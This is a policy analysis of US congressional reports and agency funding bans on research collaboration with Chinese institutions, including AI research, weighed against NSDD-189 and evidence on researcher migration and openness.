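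The staff put roughly a quarter of the Pentagon papers in the defence category, but they also cite a study by Navy investigators that put about half there, more than 2,500 out of 5,000 in 2019–2024. Different definitions or search methods probably explain much of the gap.

The committee's two later reports used shorter periods. *Fox in the Henhouse* identified about 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners. More than 700 of these involved defence institutions according to the report, or about 800 according to the press release, the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025). The press release also values the projects at more than $2.5 billion. That figure appears to cover whole projects, which may have produced many other papers, so it does not measure spending on joint work with China.

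The House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach*, published with the House intelligence committee in December 2025, did the same for the Energy Department.

| Funder and period | Papers with Chinese partners | Papers involving China's defence research base |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2014–2024 | 8,829 | More than 2,000 |
| Pentagon, June 2023–June 2025 | About 1,400 | 700–800 |
| Energy Department, June 2023–June 2025 | About 4,350 | About 2,200 |

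The two Pentagon counts overlap, so they cannot be added together.

One of the AI examples in *Fox in the Henhouse* is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, by researchers from two American universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University, which is one of the Seven Sons. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choices under uncertainty. A decision-maker in state $s$ takes action $a$, receives a reward, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability

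$$P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The aim is to choose actions that produce the most reward over time.

The Navy paid for the work through a grant on planning missions for swarms of autonomous systems. The House Select Committee on China pointed out that such models have uses in electronic warfare, cyber defence and surveillance. But the basic model dates from the 1950s, and engineers also use it to manage stock and control factory robots. The grant shows why the Navy was interested in the research, but not what Beihang learned from the collaboration that it could not have found in a textbook or the finished paper.

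### Bans on partners

The committees' main remedy is to make research funding conditional on not working with certain partners. In *CCP on the Quad*, the staff proposed stricter limits for riskier institutions. Federally funded researchers could not work on anything with the riskiest, such as military universities and the Seven Sons, and could not work with the rest of China's defence research base on dual-use, critical or emerging technologies. Both bans would still apply to work on the same subject after a grant ended, because researchers keep their expertise.

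In its 2025 reports, the committee goes further and wants the Pentagon and the Energy Department to ban research with any organisation on a US government restricted list, and with all 58 universities that it says the Chinese defence agency helps to supervise. It also wants both departments to check what researchers do after they receive a grant. Bills in Congress have included some of these ideas. Like other bans on partners, the proposed bans would apply to AI research without a change to section 734.8 or the control list.

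The committee also proposes an Energy Department ban on researchers funded by the China Scholarship Council, a Chinese government body. It objects to the presence of nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals in the department's national laboratories. Some officials had defended this by saying that Chinese scientists would see how advanced the laboratories were, go home and tell their colleagues to give up. The committee replied that China sends its best scientists because it knows what it lacks, and that China aims to leapfrog the United States rather than catch up.

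The department did not immediately answer questions from Klepper and Tang, who covered the report for the press. The next day, its counterintelligence director told a House subcommittee that the department recognised a "tangible threat" from the diversion of research (*Testimony of Jay Tilden*, 2025).

In both 2025 reports, the committee calls NSDD-189 outdated and argues that its drafters never meant it as blanket protection, particularly where authoritarian governments were concerned. That is a strange reading, because the directive grew out of the argument over Soviet access to American science. The committee's better argument is that researchers and the officials who fund them often decide what counts as fundamental, and both have reasons to choose that label. Researchers want to publish, and officials want as many applicants as possible.

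### From UCLA to an AI institute in Beijing

One of the six case studies in *CCP on the Quad* is about AI. Its subject, whom the staff call only Researcher 2, was a professor at UCLA from 2002 to 2020 and directed a centre for computer vision and robotics there. Over three decades he received at least $30 million in federal grants, some of it from the Pentagon for work on robots that could carry out surveillance.

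During those years he joined several Chinese talent programmes. In 2004 he founded a research institute near Wuhan that shared many students and visiting scholars with his UCLA centre. In 2017 he started an AI company in Los Angeles, using knowledge that the staff trace to a $500,000 NSF grant. By 2018 the company had its headquarters in China, where it grew to more than 200 people and raised more than $60 million from state-owned enterprises.

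In 2020 he returned to China full-time, took chairs at Tsinghua and Peking, and founded the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). It aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle almost any mental task. It has recruited more than 30 scientists who trained at leading American and British universities, including former members of the UCLA centre. He also began training doctoral students at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. The US government blacklisted that university the same year. The staff found at least seven recent papers by BIGAI researchers and their coauthors that acknowledged American military research funding.

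UCLA told the committee that he had received no outside research funding through the university since November 2020, when he took unpaid leave, and that he had retired in October 2022. He is still a professor emeritus. The university's answer covers the period after his leave began, but much of the staff's complaint is about the years when he held American grants and Chinese posts at the same time.

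The case is good evidence that American grants can help train people who later build a rival's institutions, but weaker evidence against the exclusion. When professors change jobs, they take their general skills with them, and no entry on the control list covers knowing how to run an AI laboratory. A narrower exclusion could have required him to seek a licence to share some unpublished American work with the Beijing Institute of Technology once it was on the Entity List. It would not have stopped him from moving to Beijing or hiring his former students.

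The staff also do not trace a particular method from UCLA to a Chinese system. They list the company's patents, including ones for recognising facial expressions and for identifying the same pedestrian in different images, but name no unpublished American technique behind them. They note that BIGAI, unlike Western companies that pursue general AI, tries to solve large tasks with small amounts of data. If it succeeds, the know-how it used may have little to do with how American companies train their largest models.

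### What the universities say about the counts

University associations object to using joint papers as evidence of a security problem. They argue that coauthorship does not show how deep a collaboration was, or even whether it was meaningful. One author might have designed the whole experiment, while another only supplied a sample. The number of joint papers is an even poorer measure of what one side learned from the other.

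The associations add that affiliations may be out of date. Papers often appear a year or more after the work, and by then an author may have moved to an institution that the investigators consider dangerous. Recent papers can also reflect research done before universities' new security rules took effect. The committee acknowledges in footnotes to its 2025 reports that many of the grants began before its search period and that peer review takes time, but it still presents the papers as evidence of continuing relationships.

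Counts of joint papers can also understate contact. They miss visiting students who never become coauthors, and the Navy investigators concluded that researchers fail to report most collaboration or report it wrongly. The true amount of contact could therefore be higher or lower than the counts suggest.

A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. China produces a large share of the world's scientific papers, so American researchers would have many Chinese coauthors even if Beijing had no plan to acquire their knowledge. To test whether the collaborations helped China's military research, investigators could compare Chinese groups that worked with Pentagon-funded Americans with similar groups that did not. If the first set advanced faster after the collaboration began, and had not already been pulling ahead, that would be evidence that the collaborations helped.

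The committee did not measure what Americans gained either. It dismisses the claim that both sides benefit equally, on the grounds that nobody has systematically interviewed the researchers or examined what they brought home. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the committee's own view that China benefits more.

The committee comes closest to tracing a benefit to China in a materials science case. It obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering that praised a 12-year partnership with an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership had helped China develop materials for advanced weapons and narrow the gap with other countries. This is much better evidence than a count of papers because it describes a result and a military use. But officials praising a foreign partner may exaggerate, and the document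 does not separate what the professor contributed from what the Chinese team would have done anyway.

Both 2025 reports recommend damage assessments to find out whether the research contributed to American weapons programmes and whether China's military obtained the same advances. This suggests that the committee had not already traced the results.

The House Select Committee on China's newer evidence mostly concerns broken rules. Along with *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), the committee released more than 700 pages of records from NSF's inspector general, which document undisclosed Chinese jobs, payments and talent programme contracts. These records support the stricter disclosure rules that JASON recommended in 2019, but an undisclosed salary is not evidence of what know-how a researcher passed on.

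The word "theft" in that title is also contentious. Stoff (2025), whose data the committee used in *Fox in the Henhouse*, told the Senate that it was "misleading and misguided" to say China was stealing secrets from academia. He argued that China's conduct in fundamental research often does not meet the criminal definition of espionage or intellectual property theft. His argument strengthens the case for reviewing the exclusion, because prosecutors can do little about legal transfers.

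### How much an AI paper leaves out

The know-how argument is strongest for things that are difficult to make. Another case study in *CCP on the Quad* describes a Berkeley professor who worked on semiconductor lasers with Pentagon support and then founded a company in China to make them. Someone who has never fabricated such a laser would struggle to do it from a paper, however clear.

AI papers usually include more of what a reader needs. Researchers often publish their code, and sometimes their data and model weights, so another group can rerun an experiment instead of rebuilding it from a description. A paper may still omit which ideas failed, how the researchers cleaned their data, or how they told a bad idea from a programming error. A Chinese partner would learn these things sooner than an outside reader. But China already has many skilled AI researchers who learn them through their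 own work, so one more university project probably adds little.

Large training runs are different, because some problems appear only when thousands of chips work together. If each chip causes interruptions at an average rate $r$, then a run on $N$ chips for time $T$ will have about

$$rNT$$

interruptions. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or roughly one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a university group with eight chips would wait almost nine months for one. It could do excellent research without ever learning how to find a faulty chip among thousands and restart the run quickly.

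Engineers on large training runs also have to decide whether a sudden rise in the model's error will correct itself or ruin weeks of work, and whether a method that worked on a small model will still work on one a hundred times larger. They can write some of this down, as Meta did, but people who have been through several runs will make better decisions than people who have only read about them. This is the kind of know-how the committee describes, and it would probably help a rival a lot. But most of it comes from runs inside companies, and the House investigators were looking at university and government research.

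The Energy Department's supercomputers are a partial exception, because they have enough chips for researchers to train large models. In *Containment Breach*, the House Select Committee on China complained that people with ties to China's defence research base had used the department's computing resources, directly or through American colleagues. The committee described joint research that used modelling software from American projects, but not the training of a large AI model. Still, a visiting researcher who helped train one on these machines would gain experience that is hard to get outside a leading company.

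The committee wants to bar Chinese nationals from using the laboratories' computers in any way that "could support" foreign research. That is far too broad, since almost anything a scientist learns could eventually support foreign research. A rule that covered only very large AI training runs on those machines would be easier to justify. It would protect the know-how that papers convey least well, without restricting ordinary university AI projects.

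## Funding bans on research with listed institutions, 2024 to 2026

Congress and the research agencies have already adopted part of what the House committee wants without changing section 734.8. They attach conditions to grants that bar researchers who accept the money from working with certain foreign institutions, however open the research is. The Pentagon's ban is in force. NSF announced a wider one in July 2026, but it had not taken effect by early December.

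A funding ban prohibits work that the export rules allow. The exclusion lets an American professor share drafts with a coauthor at a university on the Entity List. Under a funding ban, the professor would break the terms of the grant by writing the paper with that coauthor, even if they posted every draft online.

### How the Pentagon's list became a ban

The Section 1286 list is named after a section of the defence act for fiscal 2019. According to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference*, that section required the Pentagon to set up an initiative with universities that do defence research. In 2023 the Pentagon published a list of institutions and talent programmes and a policy of reviewing fundamental research for risk. The act for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to notify researchers it suspected of knowingly dealing with listed institutions,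 and created an appeals procedure.

In sections 226 and 238 of the act for fiscal 2025, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding universities to do fundamental research with listed institutions and required it to examine its research awards periodically. The Pentagon can waive the ban for an individual award on national security grounds. *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, dates the ban from fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. It reports that the ban covers coauthorship and shared equipment as well as grants and contracts.

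Section 215 of the act for fiscal 2026 extended these rules and continued a restriction on funding people who receive support from a listed institution. A professor with a research stipend from such an institution could be ineligible for Pentagon money, even for a project with no foreign partner.

In January 2026 the Pentagon, on its own initiative, added a second list, its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The department prohibited research collaboration with these companies and the use of their equipment. Congress had previously barred it from giving them contracts. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (Hu 2026), a commentary for China's official Science and Technology Daily, names Baidu among the listed companies. Baidu develops large language models, so the ban covers corporate AI laboratories as well as universities.

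The Pentagon can also widen the ban by adding institutions to its Section 1286 list. It updated the list in late July 2026, and the list now has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The additions included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading general universities that do well-regarded AI research. Americans with Pentagon grants could work with both in June but not in August, although the research had not changed.

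### Bills that would cover every agency

The SAFE Research Act, which the House included in its version of the defence bill for fiscal 2026, would have gone much further than the Pentagon's ban. According to AIP, a federation of physics societies, it would have denied federal grants to researchers and institutions with broadly defined affiliations with "hostile foreign entities". Under such a rule, a scientist with a tie to a Chinese university could lose grants for unrelated work. Congress left the proposal out of the final defence act. Two stand-alone research security bills, H.R. 5253 in the House and S. 2755 in the Senate, have not become law either.

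The U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (S. 4525) is narrower because it restricts how federal research funds are used. Researchers could not use them to "enter into, support, or carry out" a collaboration with any entity on a government restricted list, but could presumably still work with that entity on something else, using other funds. A U.S. House draft with the same title, dated 13 May 2026, has a waiver clause and would have the White House science office issue guidance.

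In June, a similar proposal appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. It uses the Entity List and several other lists, including a BIS list of military end users. Under its definition of collaboration, downloading, citing or analysing data, papers and software that anyone can lawfully get would not count as sharing data. This exemption is sensible because it leaves published science alone and restricts working relationships, through which the House investigators think know-how passes.

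Neither S. 4525 nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### What NSF announced in July

NSF did not wait for Congress. In its letter 26-022 of 8 July 2026, NSF told researchers that it would ban collaboration with entities on a set of government lists. Until then it had judged such cases individually, as Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, noted. The letter sets out three prohibitions:

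1. NSF will not fund an organisation to do research in collaboration with a listed entity or its employees.
2. Senior and key personnel on a project may not hold a post at a listed entity, or receive research support from one, for as long as the award lasts.
3. They may not collaborate with a listed entity or its employees on research that the award funds.

The first and third prohibitions concern NSF's own projects, while the second covers all of a researcher's professional activities. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warns that the second prohibition will apply to unpaid, part-time and voluntary posts. An honorary chair at a listed university would therefore disqualify a professor, even if it involved only one lecture a year on an unrelated subject.

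Ohio State's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* each count 12 lists in the letter's appendix. Other accounts seem to give different numbers because some group the lists by agency and others name only the best known. The appendix includes both Pentagon lists and lists from the Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security departments, the customs service and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

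UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, points out that Congress and the agencies created these lists under different laws and for different purposes. Silverado, a Washington think tank, separates government lists aimed at companies that help the Chinese military from lists with other foreign policy goals, such as stopping forced labour or drug trafficking. NSF would treat every entry on its 12 lists the same way, whether it is a missile laboratory or a company listed for how it treats its workers.

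When they submit a proposal, the senior researchers and an authorised university official would have to certify that they comply. The university would also have to find and stop any prohibited activity before spending NSF's money. The law firm Steptoe's briefing *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of false statements. Whistleblowers can also bring these cases.

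The act covers false statements made recklessly as well as deliberately, so a university that never checked where a coauthor worked could be liable, though an honest mistake should not make it so. Steptoe advises universities to send NSF applications through a central office instead of letting professors prepare them on their own.

NSF did not define "collaboration" in the letter. Steptoe thinks the term could include joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and projects with many institutions. It also considers whether NSF's reference to contracts could cover buying standard research tools from a listed company, though it thinks such purchases may be outside the policy.

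### Why the ban had not started by December

NSF tied the ban to its new grant manual, the Guidance on Financial Assistance, which it planned to introduce during fiscal 2027. Rochester told its researchers to expect a start on 1 October 2026, the first day of that fiscal year. NSF missed that date, then published a revised draft of the manual on 28 October and took comments until 27 November. On 4 December, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) still described the restrictions as proposed.

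It isn't clear whether existing grants will be exempt once the ban takes effect. According to its *Policies and Procedures*, NSF exempted existing awards from its previous round of security certifications, which took effect in December 2025.

Much of the delay came from a different proposal, a draft rewrite of the rules for all federal grants that the White House's Office of Management and Budget published on 29 May 2026. The American Council on Education's *Office of Management and Budget Government-Wide Regulations for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) puts the grants and other financial assistance affected at more than $1 trillion. The draft would give political appointees power over individual awards and let agencies cancel grants when their own priorities changed.

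Section 200.220 of the proposed OMB rules deals with foreign research. *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, a summary by the private university association NAICU, describes it as a ban on using federal funds for collaboration with a "covered foreign country or entity". OMB modeled the section on the Wolf Amendment, which stops scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, reported that the section would block work with a wide range of countries and could end American grants for some major scientific collaborations.

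A ban on countries is much broader than a ban on listed institutions. For example, Tsinghua University, which recruited the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Omar Yaghi from Berkeley, was not on NSF's lists in July, according to 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science magazine. An American with an NSF grant could therefore work with Yaghi under NSF's ban but not under the budget office's rule.

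In June, NSF included some of the budget office's proposals in its own draft manual. Universities and scientists objected that NSF was adopting rules that were not yet final. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported that NSF received more than 3,200 comments and removed those provisions in October. NSF kept the ban on listed entities, so the ban does not depend on the budget office's rule.

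The budget office had hoped to start on 1 October too. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that the office's proposal drew more than 340,000 comments. Congress then used a temporary spending measure to stop the office from finalising or enforcing the rule until 11 December. Unless Congress extends the block, the office can resume work on the rule after that date, and NSF has said it will then consider any related changes to its own manual.

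### A paper with a colleague in Harbin

Suppose a professor at an American university has an NSF grant to study how language models check their own reasoning. The professor wants to write a paper with a colleague at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List. Both intend to publish everything, including the code.

Before the policy, the university would have weighed the risk before deciding whether to work with a listed institution. Harvard's *Collaborations with Institutions on the Federal Restricted Parties List* (2024) based this judgement on the government's lists, warnings from federal agencies and public information. *Restricted Parties*, guidance from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, treats listed institutions as high-risk partners and warns that a federal agency may require safeguards or freeze an award. But if nobody objected, the university and its partner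 could work together, and the fundamental research exclusion let them exchange unpublished results without a licence.

| What the professor wants to do | Before the policy | Under NSF's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Write the NSF-funded paper with the colleague | Allowed, subject to checks and perhaps safeguards | Barred |
| Share unpublished code for the joint project | Allowed, if the group is free to publish it | Barred |
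| Post the finished paper and code online | Allowed | Allowed, and the colleague can use them |
| Write a separate paper together without NSF money | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Hold an unpaid post at the Harbin institute | Allowed if disclosed, but risky | Barred during the award |

The entries on joint work rest on the assumption that NSF will read "collaboration" broadly, as RPI tells its researchers to expect. The separate paper would be harder to arrange than it looks, because AI groups reuse code between projects and the NSF grant may pay a student who works on both. A cautious university might tell the professor to wait until the award ends.

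The ban can also begin to apply to a coauthor partway through a project. Rochester warns that it would apply if the professor's former doctoral student took a job in Harbin before the two finished their paper, even though the student did the work in America. The ban would not keep the know-how from the student, who already has it, and would only prevent the professor from finishing the paper with the person who knows the work best.

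The professor could still hire a doctoral student who had just graduated from the Harbin institute, because the letter restricts work with a listed entity's employees, and a graduate with no remaining post there is not an employee. This student might spend five years in the laboratory, learn far more than any foreign coauthor and then go home. So a ban on partners covers only part of the know-how problem that the House investigators describe.

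### NSF's reasons and the objections

NSF gave two main reasons in its letter. First, the government had already decided that the behaviour of these entities justified restrictions, and NSF had concluded that safeguards on individual projects were "not sufficient". Second, NSF wanted to match the Pentagon's approach so that universities would have one set of rules. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, praised the decision and urged other agencies to copy it.

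A flat ban spares officials from having to predict the military uses of each project, which JASON found difficult, and applicants cannot avoid it by describing their work as harmless. But NSF gave no example in the letter of a project on which safeguards had failed. Two years earlier, NSF's head of research security had warned against fixating on zero risk.

The promise of less paperwork is also doubtful. NSF would do fewer reviews, but universities would have to check every partner against 12 lists that different agencies keep changing. RPI tells its professors not to do these checks themselves. McKenzie reports that research organisations expect the restrictions to complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

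Universities do not object to every condition, and AAU says they supported several earlier laws on foreign threats to research. FASEB (2026), a federation of biological societies, thanked NSF for tying the ban to named lists and for protecting international conferences in the revised manual. The American Council on Education objected more strongly to NSF's first draft, mainly because the draft borrowed so much from the budget office.

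Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who had organised hundreds of colleagues against an earlier bill of Moolenaar's, told Science that the policy would only harm American science. NSF would in effect let other departments decide whom its researchers can work with. Denis Simon, a China specialist at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, worried that politicians would push more institutions onto the lists. That worry looks reasonable, since the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong weeks later.

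If the aim is to protect frontier AI, the lists are poorly suited to it. They ignore the subject of the research, so they will miss important work and stop a lot of harmless work. Tsinghua, one of China's main centres of AI research, was not on the lists at the time, so SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, an extract from Science's report, seems too strong in describing the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions. An NSF-funded researcher could have gone on developing training methods with Tsinghua but could not have studied crop disease with someone at a listed institution in Harbin.

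Chinese officials and state media have attacked the bans. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to "politicize, weaponize and instrumentalize" scientific cooperation after the Pentagon extended its list. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) argued that the lists were never meant to bar research. Hu made the same case in more detail, pointing out that the EAR do not control published research, that the Section 1260H list was made to keep companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain, and that the FCC's list concerns products on the American market.

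Hu is right about what the lists were for, but an agency can decide not to pay for work with a blacklisted company even if the original law did not forbid that work. Hu also cites a 2025 Quincy Institute report, which found that joint American and Chinese papers fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024 without slowing China's scientific rise. This is some evidence against the idea that cutting ties will hold China back in general, but it offers little evidence about particular weapons programmes or how fast China would have advanced if the joint work had continued.

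### Whether the bans fit NSDD-189

NSDD-189 allows no restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, except where a statute authorizes them. Choosing whom to work with is part of conducting research, so a ban on certain partners requires a statute.

Congress wrote the Pentagon's ban on Section 1286 institutions into the defence acts, so the ban may be bad policy, but it does not conflict with the directive. The Pentagon's decision to add the Section 1260H companies is harder to justify. The defence acts required the department to list those companies and barred it from giving them contracts, which is different from telling a university not to write papers with them.

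NSF's letter also cites no law that bans its researchers from working with anyone on 12 lists. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress did require some research security conditions, such as a certification that researchers do not belong to harmful foreign talent programmes. But AAU notes that the act also said policies on those programmes should not prohibit international collaboration.

NSF could argue that its general legal power to set grant terms satisfies the exception. But every funding agency has some power of that kind, so this reading would let agencies impose almost any restriction they liked. NSF could also argue that nobody has to take its money, but that does not help much, because NSDD-189 is specifically about government-funded research.

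The best defence of NSF's ban is that it leaves research results unrestricted. The main policy statement in NSDD-189 concerns keeping the "products" of fundamental research unrestricted, and an NSF-funded group could still publish everything it found, so the ban is much milder than a veto on papers. But this defence does not account for the word "conduct" in the directive, so the more natural reading is that the ban conflicts with it. The budget office's rule would have the same difficulty, since it would be a regulation rather than a statute.

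The conflict may not matter much in practice, because NSDD-189 is a statement of presidential policy that a university would probably struggle to enforce in court against the president's agencies. Congress could remove the conflict by passing S. 4525.

The bans could also affect the exclusion itself. NSF wants its researchers to accept a restriction on their partners, partly for national security reasons, and a project can lose the exclusion by accepting restrictions of that kind. The exclusion should survive, because an NSF group would still be free to publish. But Berkeley Lab's warning about citizenship limits on research teams gives some reason for doubt, since a limit on where coauthors work is similar. If BIS decided that the NSF restriction was disqualifying, NSF would have narrowed the exclusion for every project it funds, even though the definition had not changed.

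## The universities' claim that openness keeps the United States ahead

Universities say that the United States leads in science because its research is open. They argue that open laboratories attract talented foreigners, most of whom stay, and that free exchange speeds up discovery, so restricting it harms the country more than it protects it. There is strong evidence that foreign researchers come and stay, and fairly strong evidence that official suspicion drives some of them away and makes others less productive. But no study appears to have measured how much these effects depend on the fundamental research exclusion.

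### How the National Academies' argument has changed

In 1982 the Corson panel expected American industry and the armed forces to "run faster" than the Soviet Union, so that by the time a rival had copied something, Americans would have moved on to something better. This approach works best for a country that is already ahead.

By 2009 the National Academies no longer took the US lead for granted. John Hennessy, then president of Stanford, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, led a committee that called the existing controls "broken". According to *Hennessy urges Obama to overhaul export controls*, they wanted Barack Obama to order changes to export and visa rules in the month he took office. PRI's *Technology* (2009) quotes their description of the rules as a "technological Maginot Line", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

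The main point of the National Academies' *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) was that the United States had once worried about science flowing out and now had to make sure that it flowed in. The report recommended openness unless someone could make a compelling case for a restriction, and recommended that officials give scientific competitiveness the same weight as military effects.

A later National Academies report, *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), went further in admitting that conditions had changed. It listed several outdated assumptions behind American policy, including that the country had an overwhelming advantage in new technology and could protect it by out-innovating its rivals. Yet the report still argued that an "innovation leader" can tolerate losing some knowledge and know-how because it can advance faster than its rivals. These two positions are hard to reconcile,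 because a leak matters more when the lead is smaller.

The committee's advice does not depend on a large lead. The committee wanted the president to reaffirm the policy of NSDD-189, and it wanted agencies to decide before each award whether the work belonged in an open or a restricted setting. Whoever wanted a restriction would have to justify it. Universities could do restricted work in separate facilities near campus.

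University associations make a similar case in Washington. COGR, which represents research universities on federal grant rules, has long defended the exclusion. The AAU urges Congress to avoid duplicating existing security measures and to reject policies that make it harder to attract foreign researchers. It also welcomed a report from a National Academies roundtable. According to the AAU's *National Academies Report Says U.S. Must Prioritize Research Security*, the report called for protection against espionage, continued openness and more federal money for research.

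Individual scholars have also supported openness. Clark's *Being Tough on China is Bad for Science* describes a Nature commentary in which three senior American scientists, including David Victor of the University of California San Diego, and three senior Chinese scientists called for both countries to preserve their scientific ties.

### Whether openness is what attracts researchers

Non-citizens have earned more than half of American doctorates in AI-related subjects since 2003, according to White House economists cited in ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025). Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) sampled 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those with an undergraduate degree from China, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones.

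American institutions then came to depend more on researchers educated in China. In the 2019 sample, 27% of researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China. By 2022, 38% did, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Over the same three years, though, Chinese institutions' share of the conference's top researchers rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%.

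None of this shows that people come because research is open. A student may choose an American university for its professors, its computers or the salaries its graduates earn. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 41 of the Chinese-origin researchers still in the United States in 2025 worked for companies, more than half of them for seven of the largest technology firms. Those firms keep many of their best methods secret, so secrecy evidently does not deter everyone. But many of these researchers had moved to companies from universities, where people need to publish to build a career.

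Openness probably affects whether foreign students can join a laboratory more than which country they choose. If the law kept them out of AI research, many laboratories would struggle to find members. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) reports that 72% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences are foreign. It warns that universities could no longer do effective AI research if Commerce controlled a wide range of advanced AI technology. That warning leaves out the fundamental research exclusion, which would still protect results that a university group intended to publish unless BIS also narrowed the definition.

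The best evidence on what affects where students choose to study comes from Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*. They collected public CVs from ORCID, a website where researchers list their work, and used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese. Their doctoral sample had 129,223 students who started between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, when relations between the United States and China worsened, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead.

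The decline began before the main government measures. It also affected ethnically Chinese people from third countries, and it was steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states. Earlier research had found no rise in visa refusals that could explain it. Flynn and colleagues concluded that students were reacting to a hostile atmosphere more than to specific rules.

If they are right, a narrower exclusion could deter many more people than it restricted, particularly if it singled out Chinese nationals. A rule that affected only a few dozen chip laboratories might still persuade a machine learning student to study in Toronto instead of the United States. For the same reason, keeping the current definition would not bring back students who already feel unwelcome.

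### Who stays and who leaves

Government figures show that most foreign scientists who earn American doctorates stay in the United States. The table compares the NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), which uses 2023 data, with the previous edition, NCSES (2024). The percentages are the shares still living in the country about five years after graduation.

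| Group | 2015–17 graduates | 2017–19 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 71% | 73% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | 79% | 75% |
| Citizens of China | 88% | 83% |
| Citizens of India | 79% | 86% |

A stay rate of 83% is still high, but the number of Chinese graduates who had left rose from about 1,700 to about 2,700, partly because the later group was larger. The increase in the stay rate for Indian graduates makes it less likely that the United States had become less attractive to everyone. The figures are survey estimates, so small changes may be noise, and the agency changed how it classifies subjects between the two editions.

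Sheehan and Zhuang found that leading AI researchers stayed at an even higher rate. They followed the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 were elsewhere. The sample is small, but the true share who stayed is probably above 80%.

The ten who went to China included some unusually influential people. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Another founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. So a high average stay rate does not show how much China gains. A fair account must also include the 87 who stayed, some of whom may be just as important to American companies.

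Another way to study returnees is to start with a successful Chinese company and trace its researchers' past careers. The Hoover Institution's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, does this for 356 people who wrote seven papers for DeepSeek. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and another 80 had worked or studied in the United States at some point. Most of the 80 are now in China, and they are the most cited group among the DeepSeek authors.

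This finding is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's because the two studies measure different things. People who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China, so the DeepSeek sample can't show how often American-trained researchers return to China. It does show that American training contributed to a leading Chinese laboratory. It also shows that China can now staff much of such a laboratory with people who never left, and nothing the United States does to its own universities will affect them.

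Some evidence of damage to American faculties is weaker than it looks. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had become professors there since 2018, which the study takes as a sign that tensions had driven out older colleagues. But it also reports that their total number had grown by about 10% a year. At that rate, even if nobody left, the share who had joined in the past seven years would be

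$$1 - \frac{1}{1.1^7} \approx 0.49.$$

Ordinary growth is therefore enough to explain the result.

### What the investigations did to research

In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to 77 cases before the department ended it in 2022. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, also started its own investigations in 2018, mostly into scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. These episodes are the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when the government treats scientific ties with China as a danger.

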